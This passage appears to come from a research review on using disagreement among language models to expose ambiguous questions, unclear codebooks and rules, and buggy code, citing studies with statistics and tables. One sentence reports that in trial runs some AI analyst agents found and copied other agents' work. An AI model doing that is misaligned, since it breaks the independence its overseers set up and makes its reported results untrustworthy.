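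These results suggest that the pattern of answers gives some information about the cause, but not enough to sort individual questions reliably. If the labels were accurate, clarification should have helped little on questions labeled as knowledge gaps, but it helped more than half as much on those as on questions labeled ambiguous. This may be partly because clarified questions also contain hints. The labels for missing knowledge had stronger support. Nan and colleagues searched the web for the fact that the second model had identified as missing and added a passage about it to the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions it was uncertain about rose from 30% to 72%, though any relevant passage might have produced some of that gain.

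The method also starts only when a model's own answers vary. It can't help if a model interprets the question the same way every time, which is when a second model from another developer would be most useful.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Much of the research on disagreement between models uses it to detect wrong answers rather than hidden assumptions, and this works fairly well on factual questions.

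Hamidieh and colleagues compare disagreement among one model's own answers with disagreement between models. They take several answers from one model and several from others, and score how similar each pair is in meaning. The model's own uncertainty is one minus the average similarity among its answers. The total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Subtracting the model's own uncertainty from the total gives a measure of how far the models disagree beyond each model's ordinary variation. For example, if a model gives the same answer every time and its average similarity to the others is 0.4, its own uncertainty is 0 and the total is 0.6, all of which comes from disagreement between models.

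Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of similar size from different developers on ten tasks. When a model's own answers were stable, its disagreement with the other models was noticeably higher for wrong answers than for right ones. When its own answers varied a lot, comparing it with the other models added less information. Comparing models can therefore catch a kind of mistake that asking one model repeatedly misses. But two models that have each settled on a different reading of the question will produce the same pattern, with no variation within either model and a large difference between them. They found their measure most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, where different readings are least likely to explain the disagreement.

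Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a cheaper method in which the second model never writes an answer. It processes the question together with the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each piece of that answer. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p),

where T is the number of pieces and p is the probability the second model gives to each one. If an answer has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 each, the score is about 1.1. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. Llama 3 8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, for instance, and Qwen2.5 7B gave "1942" a low probability.

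On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's uncertainty. For the pairs of models that differed clearly in accuracy, Gorbett and Jana also tried two checks that take more compute. One compares the two models' answers, and the other measures how much ten answers from the first model vary in meaning.

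| Signal (average AUROC) | MMLU | Trivia with a source passage | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Variation in the first model's ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Simply comparing the models' answers, as a user with a panel would, was the best signal on three of the four tests and nearly the best on the other. It worked best in mathematics, where two models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Perplexity can fail badly when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with almost equal accuracy on trivia, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

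This is good evidence that a split predicts error when a question has one correct answer. But it shows little about how often a split signals a hidden premise, because the benchmarks count only one answer as correct, so whenever two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. Gorbett and Jana suggest using high scores to find "hard or ambiguous examples" for training, so they accept that disagreement can have more than one cause.

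Even when models disagree because some of them are wrong, missing knowledge, the usual explanation, may not be the reason. If a model lacks some piece of knowledge, it should fail every question that needs it, so across many models those questions should tend to be right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this prediction by giving 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and looking for groups of questions with this pattern. Ali compared the eigenvalues of the correlations between questions, each of which measures the strength of one shared pattern, with those from simulations in which the models differed only in overall skill.

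The strongest pattern that skill didn't explain came from models' preference for certain answer letters. One small model, Llama 3.2 1B, chose "A" in 81% of its replies, so it appeared to know the answers to questions whose correct option was A. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. The remaining pattern was on the edge of statistical significance and depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-identical ones.

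The test wasn't sensitive enough to rule out shared gaps in knowledge. In simulations, it usually missed a second skill half as strong as the first. But it shows that an incidental detail of format can look like ignorance, and could also look like a difference in interpretation. A user who gives a panel lettered options should rotate them before drawing conclusions from a disagreement.

### How often should good models disagree?

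To judge how strongly disagreement among a panel of models suggests a hidden assumption, a user needs to know how often panels disagree on questions that leave nothing out. That rate is high even for accurate models.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, start from an eighteenth-century result about voting. If advisers are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. Sasahara and colleagues point out that visible disagreement also becomes more likely. Suppose n advisers answer a yes/no question and each is right with probability p. They all agree if they are all right, with probability pⁿ, or all wrong, with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one dissenting answer is therefore

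1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ.

Three advisers who are each right 90% of the time will disagree on 27% of perfectly clear questions (1 − 0.729 − 0.001 = 0.27). With 20 such advisers, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. For two advisers who are each 90% accurate, it gives an 18% chance of disagreement on a yes/no question. Shared errors tend to make disagreement rarer, so a real panel may not match the formula. Measurements that Sasahara and colleagues cite still put disagreement between pairs of frontier models at 16–38% on multiple-choice benchmarks.

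An invented example shows how this baseline affects the evidence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions have a hidden premise, and that a panel of three models splits on 70% of these and on 27% of the 800 complete questions.

| | Panel splits | Panel agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No hidden premise | 216 | 584 | 800 |
| **Total** | **356** | **644** | **1,000** |

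Of the 356 questions that split the panel, 140 have a hidden premise. A split therefore raises the probability of a hidden premise from 20% to about 39%, and agreement lowers it to about 9%. A split is enough to justify looking for a premise, but most searches would find none.

The 70% is also a high estimate. Suppose the three models in the earlier example, which each favour the same reading 95% of the time, also each answer correctly 90% of the time for the reading they take. If wrong answers rarely coincide, the models would split on only about 37% of incomplete questions. A split would then raise the probability of a hidden premise from 20% to just 26%.

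Adding models doesn't solve this, and can make the existence of a split less informative. Twenty independent models at 90% accuracy would disagree on 88% of complete questions. Even if they also split on every incomplete question, a split would only raise the probability of a hidden premise from 20% to 22%. The number of models in the minority is more informative with a panel this large. Ordinary error should produce about two, so if eight models gave the same minority answer, a second reading of the question would be a much better explanation than eight independent errors.

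### Should an ambiguous question make models hesitate?

Rhodes (2026) argues in *Not Self-Decidable* that if a question is truly ambiguous, models should be unsure about it rather than confidently contradict one another. Rhodes therefore concludes that a large set of disagreements reflects unreliable models, not unclear questions. If correct, this objection would undermine the search for hidden assumptions even where models often disagree.

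Rhodes had four models from three developers sort the conditions in various rules into two types. A condition was *decidable* if a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts, and otherwise it needed *judgment*. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Whether a disclosure met the deadline is decidable, but whether a conflict is "material" needs judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but far less on conditions from regulatory text, where kappa was 0.20–0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o labelled 41 of these 231 regulatory conditions decidable, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 145 decidable.

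Rhodes argues that real ambiguity would have made the models hedge without leaning in any particular direction, and that each model's label should have stayed the same when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. Instead, the models gave firm and opposite labels, each with its own bias, and some reversed their labels after trivial rewording.

The models didn't hedge, but this proves little because the instructions prohibited hedging and allowed only the two labels. Models seldom ask for clarification even when they can, and Su and Cardie found that giving them relevant passages made them ask even less often.

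A consistent bias doesn't rule out ambiguity either, because a model that settles on one reading without stating it will keep applying it. When Rhodes repeated the test months later, the three models that hadn't changed gave the same labels 97–99% of the time. The differences between GPT-4o's and Llama's labels also followed a pattern, in that Llama labeled as decidable all but two of the conditions that GPT-4o did. This pattern would arise if the two models had different thresholds for how much interpretation a "fixed procedure" may involve, and the instructions may not have settled that for the harder cases.

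If ambiguity depends on the model, we should also expect models to contradict each other confidently. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if it can reach none of a question's valid answers, answer if it can reach one, and ask which reading the user wants if it can reach two or more. If two models have each learned about only one Jungle Book film, and not the same one, they should therefore give contradictory answers without hesitation, even though the question is ambiguous.

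This kind of ambiguity is hard to measure. Tang and colleagues have a model list possible answers, write a clarified question for each one, and answer each clarified question several times. They keep an answer only if the model gives it consistently. For GPT-5.5, this method found exactly the right set of answers on about 20% of 1,000 ambiguous questions. The rate is low partly because the dataset's own answer lists contain errors. Most existing measures did little better than chance at identifying which questions were ambiguous for a given model.

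The rewording test is the strongest part of Rhodes's case. When neutral phrases were added around a condition, Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of disputed conditions and 5% of clear ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 7%. A model with a settled reading shouldn't change its label because of neutral phrases. Llama, however, changed its label slightly less often on disputed conditions than on clear ones. A model could also switch between two reasonable readings when the wording changes, so instability alone doesn't show that there was only one right label.

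A better test is to state the standard more fully and see whether the models agree. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples, the share of disputed conditions from the EU's AI Act fell from 65% to 34%, as expected if an unstated standard had caused part of the disagreement. But where the models newly agreed on regulatory text, they matched the reference labels only 58% of the time. A different set of equally correct examples raised this to 76%. If the reference labels are right, some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. Another language model assigned those labels, though, and Rhodes concedes that some of the conditions have no single correct type.

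## Do models disagree more where the instructions are unclear?

Rhodes's models disagreed about far fewer conditions once the instructions included a decision procedure and worked examples. Research on text coding, written rules and software also suggests that models disagree more where an instruction leaves something open. The few researchers who then rewrote the instruction usually saw less disagreement.

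### Coding political texts

Political scientists often sort thousands of speeches or articles into categories. They write a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for applying it, and coders use it to label the texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated part of this work for 14 published studies. For each study, they picked one yes-or-no category, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen models from six developers labelled the texts. The three researchers, PhD students with training in political science, also labelled them, without discussing the texts with each other. In addition, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study.

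Most of the original studies had not published a codebook, so the team had GPT-5.5 draft one from each article and then corrected the drafts. They asked for definitions and rules of no more than ten words, so the codebooks leave a lot unspecified.

The three researchers agreed much more on some tasks than on others. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive language in parliament. The team treated the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 as more reliable.

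To measure how far the models disagreed about a single text, they used *Gini impurity*,

2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the panel differ, if the same model can come up twice. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. A 10–3 vote scores 2 × 10/13 × 3/13, or about 0.36, and a 7–6 vote scores just under 0.50.

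| Average Gini impurity among the 13 models | Researchers agreed | Researchers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable tasks | 0.075 (565 texts) | 0.250 (135 texts) |
| Less reliable tasks | 0.085 (440 texts) | 0.239 (260 texts) |

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the researchers. Even on those texts, the average disagreement scores are slightly below the score for an 11–2 vote (0.26), so a small panel could easily miss the problem. Three of the 13 models picked at random would all agree on an 11–2 text 58% of the time.

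People may also disagree about a text because it is difficult, and everyone may make mistakes on the same difficult texts. To check this, the team recruited two specialists in the subject of one study and three in the subject of another. Each specialist labelled the ten texts from their study on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, where chance would give 50%. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain their disagreement, since they work on the subject, but the comparison covers only 40 texts.

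The contested texts also reveal gaps in the codebooks. One task was to decide whether a United Nations speech framed climate change as a security threat. In one contested speech, the Maldives warned that global warming threatened the country's existence, but mentioned no conflict. The codebook listed existential harm as a borderline case but didn't specify a label for it. In the task on emotive language, some contested passages consisted largely of the thanks and praise that members of parliament routinely offer each other, and the codebook had no rule on whether such courtesies count as emotive.

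Nakamura and colleagues also tried to predict disagreement from features of the texts, such as length, rare words, hedging, negation and unclear pronouns. The researchers disagreed more about longer texts, but no feature clearly predicted disagreement among the models. This fits the examples, where the speech is worded clearly enough but it is uncertain how the rule applies to it.

The three authors who labelled the texts also planned the study and prepared the codebooks, which weakens the design. The team therefore repeated the comparison on three other datasets, using coding instructions that other researchers had written. The models again disagreed more on texts that divided the three authors. Two of these datasets included the original coders' individual labels. For nostalgia in party manifestos, average Gini impurity was 0.16 where those coders agreed and 0.30 where they didn't. For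 economic and social policy in British manifestos, it was 0.28 and 0.36, a difference just short of statistical significance. The link between model and human disagreement therefore doesn't seem to depend on who did the coding.

### What happened when the codebook changed

Such comparisons can't prove that unclear instructions cause the disagreement. A better test is to change the instructions and keep the texts the same. Nakamura and colleagues did this for a study of the advice that US officials gave during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters, and many texts discussed both. The three researchers' agreement (alpha) was about 0.27 with the first codebook and rose to 0.64 after they revised it and labelled the same texts again.

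Most of the recent models followed, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers, about as good as the researchers' agreement with each other. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two of the smallest and oldest models, did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because they couldn't keep track of the longer instructions. Clarifying instructions can therefore create new disagreement if a panel includes weak models. Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. This is sensible for a research team, but someone with a single question has no human labels to compare with.

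This is the study's most important result for anyone looking for hidden assumptions, but it has several limits. The team tested only one revised codebook, for a task that had plenty of room to improve because its agreement was among the three lowest. The researchers had also seen all the texts before, and one of them had written the revision, so they might have agreed more on a second attempt whatever the codebook said.

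The team randomly assigned 10 crowd workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, with the same 20 texts. Gini impurity was 0.42 among workers with the old codebook and 0.29 among those with the new one. Agreement with the researchers was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference that chance could explain. Because the assignment was random, the researchers' familiarity with the texts can't explain why workers with the new codebook agreed more with each other. This is good evidence that the new codebook caused the increase, but it comes from 22 people and a single task.

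It is less clear which part of the revision helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, but the two codebooks printed in their appendix differ mainly in four added examples, two military and two political. If they used the printed versions, the examples produced most of the improvement. That would matter because an example can lead coders to agree without anyone stating the missing rule, which leaves the assumption hidden.

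More agreement also doesn't mean better labels. A codebook that told coders to call every mixed text "military" would produce plenty of agreement and a poor measure of political advice. Under the new codebook, the researchers disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with each other, which is some evidence that they hadn't simply converged on a private definition.

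The effect was smaller in a broader experiment. The team divided the prompt into six parts, such as the definition, the classification rules and a description of the data, and tested every combination on all 14 tasks with seven models. Including the classification rules raised the models' agreement with the human labels by about three percentage points on average, more than any other part did. Some improvement was likely, because the human coders had used the same rules. The rules were very short, and a ten-word sentence may not settle the cases people disagree on. Still, the modest average suggests that the Cold War task was unusually easy to fix.

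### When a text stays unclear

Some texts remain open to two labels even under a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range in these cases. Suppose that 30 of 100 speeches clearly belong to a category, 50 clearly don't, and 20 could go either way. The share that belongs is then between 30%, if none of the unclear speeches count, and 50%, if they all do. In general,

(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ ≤ θ ≤ (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ],

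where N is the number of texts, θ is the share of them in the category, Yᵢ is 1 if text i gets a yes, and Aᵢ is 1 if the text is ambiguous.

Checking thousands of texts for ambiguity by hand would take too long, so the team uses disagreement among models as a first guess and corrects it with a random sample that people review. Suppose a panel of models flags 150 of 1,000 texts as ambiguous. People then review 100 texts chosen at random and find 20 ambiguous, while the panel had flagged 15 of the same 100. Each reviewed text represents ten, so the five extra cases add 50 to the panel's count, and the corrected estimate is 200. This estimate is right on average even if the panel is a poor guide to ambiguity, though it is then less precise.

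The team tried this on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. They wanted to know whether the permanent members of the Security Council and small island states were more or less likely than other countries to treat climate change as a security issue. Even after refining the codebook, they judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. Labeling such passages differently was enough to reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Standard methods gave much more precise estimates, but only because they assumed that every passage had one correct label.

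This approach also suits an ordinary question with a missing premise that nobody can settle. If a question about salaries doesn't make clear whether "football" means soccer, an honest reply gives the salary for each meaning. But the range of answers depends on the list of ambiguous cases. If everyone reads an ambiguous text the same way by habit, it never gets onto the list, and the range is too narrow.

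### Conflicts and gaps in a developer's rules

Unlike a codebook, which covers one narrow task, the rules AI companies write for their models have to cover almost any request, so they have more chances to conflict or leave something out. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used disagreement between models to look for faults in the Model Spec, the long document in which OpenAI publishes its rules.

Each of the team's requests set two values against each other. For each value, the team calculated the standard deviation of the models' 0-to-6 scores, and used the larger of the two as the request's disagreement score. If half the models scored 3 on a value and the other half scored 6, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the team's threshold for high disagreement.

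They then checked replies from five OpenAI models. A reply failed if at least two of the three judge models labeled it a violation of the Model Spec or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

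In a finer comparison, all five models failed on 0.7% of the scenarios with the lowest disagreement and 9.7% of those with the highest. Zhang and colleagues reason that when five models respond very differently, at least one should comply if the rules allow a compliant reply. If all five fail, the rules may be at fault.

Some of their examples support the idea that models disagree more where the instructions are unclear. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict information that could cause harm. One user asked for information that was potentially dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Supplying it conflicted with the safety restrictions, and refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions. The rules on restricted content didn't cover this risk, so the models couldn't use them to decide between the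 two.

In another scenario, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One reply stressed fairness and another stressed market conditions. Both failed because the Model Spec requires models to take an objective point of view. That requirement is ambiguous here, since it isn't obvious what an objective view of fair pricing would be.

The judges' own disagreements were sometimes more revealing. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a detailed list of other topics. OpenAI's o3 judged the reply compliant because nothing in it was false, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. The judges had made different assumptions about whether a reply can be factual if it leaves out important facts, and a sentence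 added to the rules could settle the question.

The statistics are weaker evidence than the examples. Hard requests could make models both disagree and break rules, even if the rules were clear. The table allows a rough check. Among the random scenarios in which at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% (1.1 divided by 23.9). Among the scenarios with at least one failure and high disagreement between the OpenAI models, all five failed in 6.2% (5.1 divided by 82.1). With samples of this size, chance could easily account for the difference. Most of the increase in shared failures therefore came with a general increase in failures, as it would if the requests were harder. However, the share of shared failures didn't fall, even though more varied replies should have made it more likely that at least one would comply, and this is some evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view.

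The results also depend heavily on the judges, who agreed moderately (kappa = 0.42). Claude Sonnet 4 marked 48% of replies as failing, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each marked about 36%. The replies o3 judged included its own. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a reply, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the highest-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%. Unclear rules may explain much of the judges' disagreement, but if so, their verdicts are an unreliable way to count violations of those rules.

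The five tested models all came from OpenAI, so they were not independently trained. This is partly an advantage for testing the Model Spec, because OpenAI meant all five to follow it and differences between companies' policies can't explain their disagreements. But the models may also share a habit that violates it without causing any disagreement, as when all five refused to write a one-sided essay against vaccines.

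Disagreement can also occur when every reply is acceptable. All five OpenAI models passed on 17.9% of the scenarios that divided them most. In one of these, a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The rules didn't specify how much help to offer with a refusal, and OpenAI may be content to leave that open.

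### Rewording rules and reading laws

Zhang and colleagues did not rewrite the Model Spec and test the models again. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so, using 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Five models from three developers judged whether each chatbot reply in a set of real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

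The team first kept the rules unchanged and told all five models how to interpret them. Lawyers have long argued over whether to read a statute narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its purpose, and He and colleagues turned 12 such approaches into instructions and tested them on the five rules that had divided the models most. Disagreement was usually highest, or nearly so, when the models had no instruction about interpretation, so one thing the rules had left unstated was how to read them. The approaches that worked varied by rule. Many of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement over a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

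They then reworded five other rules, which cut disagreement, measured by entropy, to almost nothing. For a rule that replies must "minimize overall threats to humanity", entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the wording became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". But the panel was a single model, Qwen2.5 32B, prompted with the 12 approaches in turn. The experiment therefore shows that rewording can make one model's readings converge, but not whether models from different developers would converge too.

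One of the revisions suggests why it worked. The original rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new one said that it must not "promote or condone" them. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. Under a strict reading, a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the new one. The hidden assumption was probably about whether a reply on another subject can comply by saying nothing about torture. The new wording settles this, but it also requires less, since a reply about slavery could now be neutral. He and colleagues had seven people check the revisions for changes in meaning, and most saw no substantial change in the versions the team selected. The example still shows how a procedure that rewards agreement can weaken a rule.

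Judges face the same problem with statutes. The US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of terms such as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticizes this approach for assuming that a term has one correct meaning, which would be a mistake even if the model were excellent. In a classic example, careful readers disagree about whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. One model's confident answer would hide that disagreement. If a panel of models gave different answers, a judge would at least see that the meaning is open to argument.

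The ambulance example also shows why it helps to ask about specific cases, since "No vehicles in the park" sounds clear until someone has to apply it to an ambulance. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses specific cases to measure how ambiguous a policy is. Raters decide whether the policy permits each case, and its score is their average disagreement across the cases, calculated as twice the Gini impurity so that it runs from 0 to 1. The team wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a precise legal test, and applied them to 20 real campus controversies.

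Simulated raters, all played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked the policies in roughly the same order as human raters did, with a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker correlation. A user who suspects a hidden assumption may therefore learn more from giving the models a few concrete cases than from asking them whether the question is clear. However, the human comparison covers only one subject, and it tested one model playing many roles rather than separately trained models.

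Hardly anyone has checked such measures against real disputes. Dong and colleagues mention an exception from 2026, in which Hall and Paschal had a model score how clearly prediction-market contracts were worded. The scores predicted which contracts people later disputed, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Their method used a checklist written for such contracts rather than disagreement between models, but the same dispute records could be used to test a panel of models.

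### Programs that behave differently

Software allows unusually precise comparisons, because a computer can run two programs on the same input and check whether the outputs match. Engineers call this differential testing. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that if two programs written to the same specification produce different outputs, at least one has a bug. This holds only if the specification allows a single output for that input.

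Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, one program returns 3, 1, 2 and another returns 1, 2, 3. Both do what the user asked, but the different outputs show that the user didn't say whether the original order matters. As with the park rule, only some cases reveal the missing premise. Given 1, 2, 2, both programs return 1, 2.

ClarifyGPT, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024, automates this search. It has a model write several programs for the same request and runs them on generated inputs. If the outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous and asks the user a clarifying question. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that the system discards the input that exposed the ambiguity once the user has answered. It proposes keeping the decision as an executable record, so that the assumption remains explicit in later work.

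Unclear requests seem to produce more varied programs. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements increased variation both between models and between one model's attempts, and it advises developers to treat large differences in behaviour as a warning to clarify the request. But one model can also repeat the same misreading across its attempts. In a case from *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs for an ambiguous request, and all 20 behaved identically and followed the wrong reading, even though the request included an example that pointed to the right one. A model from another developer might have read the request correctly, but this case doesn't test that.

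Starting from disagreement can also produce too many questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), ClarifyGPT asks many that aren't needed. This is predictable, since bugs also make programs differ. The system that *CONTRA* introduces instead starts by suggesting questions that the request may have left open. It then writes programs for two plausible answers to each question and keeps the question only if the programs reliably behave differently.

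This directly checks whether an assumption affects the result, and it did better than two existing coding agents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its questions that were needed with the share of needed questions it asked, was 19.9%, against 9.6% for Claude Code and 10.6% for OpenHands. A score of 19.9% is still low. If the two shares were equal, only about one in five of its questions would be needed, and it would miss about four in five of the needed questions.

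## Can the pattern of disagreement identify which assumption is missing?

Disagreement between models may show that a question left an assumption unstated without showing which one. When two programs give different outputs for the same input, that input often reveals the choice behind the difference. In data analysis, if many analysts answer the same question and record their choices, a researcher can check which choice separates the high answers from the low ones. In one experiment, a single unstated choice accounted for nearly all of the disagreement, but in others the recorded choices explained very little.

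### The choices that research teams don't report

Scientists encountered this problem before they had AI agents. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a well-known 2018 study in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams investigate whether dark-skinned soccer players receive more red cards than light-skinned ones. Using the same data, 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In 2024, Albert Menkveld and colleagues reported on 164 finance teams that tested six hypotheses about a futures market. The spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within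 a single team's analysis.

A *fork* is a point in an analysis where analysts can reasonably make different choices, such as which players to leave out, which other factors to adjust for, or how to define the outcome. Ten forks with two options each allow 1,024 analyses, and a published paper usually reports only a few. A *multiverse analysis* runs many or all of the defensible combinations to see how far the conclusion depends on those choices.

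Comparing a few finished analyses is a poor way to identify the assumption behind a disagreement. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and no two teams prepared the images the same way. When two analyses differ in a dozen ways, their results don't show which difference caused the disagreement.

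It is also debatable whether such a spread comes from the analysts or from the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study "tests not one but several hypotheses". The data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas such as jobs, pensions and housing, so teams that looked at pensions answered a different question from teams that looked at housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but explain that they wanted to imitate the common situation in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The two positions are compatible. If a vague hypothesis caused part of the spread, the spread might help researchers find where the hypothesis is vague.

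### Dollars or shares

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, adapted the finance experiment for AI agents, which write and run their own code. They used 150 Claude agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The data were about seven billion rows of trading records from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For each of six questions, an agent had to choose a measure, estimate its average yearly change, and submit a report with the code. Gao and Xiao kept the agents apart because some had found and copied others' work in trial runs. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

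One question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents added up the dollars that changed hands and found that volume had grown by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it had shrunk by about 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because SPY's price roughly doubled over the period, so the value of the trading could rise while the number of shares fell. For example, if trading goes from 100 million shares a day at $200 to 75 million at $400, its value rises from $20 billion to $30 billion. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader couldn't tell from the margin of error in a single report that another agent might find the opposite.

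The *interquartile range* shows how much of the disagreement came from this one choice. It is the distance between the estimate a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the one three-quarters of the way up. For volume, the range was 10.69 percentage points, from −4.60 to 6.09. It was only 0.25 points among the agents that used dollars and 0.11 among those that counted shares.

The other statistic is the share of variance that a choice explains,

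R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from group averages) / (sum of squared distances from the overall average).

Suppose two agents use dollars and report 7 and 5, while two others count shares and report −5 and −7. The overall average is 0, and the squared distances from it sum to 148. The group averages are 6 and −6, and the squared distances from those sum to 4. R² is therefore 1 − 4/148, or about 0.97. In the actual experiment, the choice between dollars and shares had an R² of 0.95.

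In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, an earlier account of the experiment, Gao and Xiao (2026) describe how they traced the split to this choice. A separate agent recorded about 30 choices from each analyst's code, and Gao and Xiao then tested the main choices on which the analysts differed, one at a time. This is the clearest known case of a split that makes the missing premise clear, since anyone who sees the two groups knows that the question should have said "in dollars" or "in shares". However, Gao and Xiao only sorted existing answers by measure and didn't give the agents a corrected question to see whether the disagreement went away.

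### When one fork isn't enough

The other five questions gave less tidy results.

| Question | Interquartile range, all agents | Leading fork | R² | Interquartile range, agents that chose alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.95 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Which measure | 0.62 | 1.35–2.59 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 0.14 | 1.26–3.26 |
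| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Which measure | 0.16 | 1.45–2.73 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Raw values or logarithms | 0.21 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Raw values or logarithms | 0.88 | 0.003–0.11 |

(The last figure for price impact leaves out a third measure that only six agents used.)

A fork can have a high R² and still be unimportant. The question about the quoted spread defined it, in nearly these words, as the gap between the best price at which someone can buy and the best price at which they can sell. All 150 agents found that the spread had narrowed, typically by about 6.2% a year. Whether an agent fitted a trend to the raw values or to their logarithms explained 88% of the variance in the estimates, but the estimates varied very little. The choice didn't affect the answer to the question, so it was not a hidden assumption.

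The realized spread had the opposite problem. It estimates what a dealer earns on a trade by comparing the trade's price with the market price a little later. The agents disagreed a lot, but the leading fork, whether to count all trades equally or give more weight to large ones, explained only 14% of the variance. The agents also had to choose the delay, because the question said "some time after the trade", and work out from the records whether the buyer or the seller had started each trade. Specifying only the weighting would have removed just part of the disagreement.

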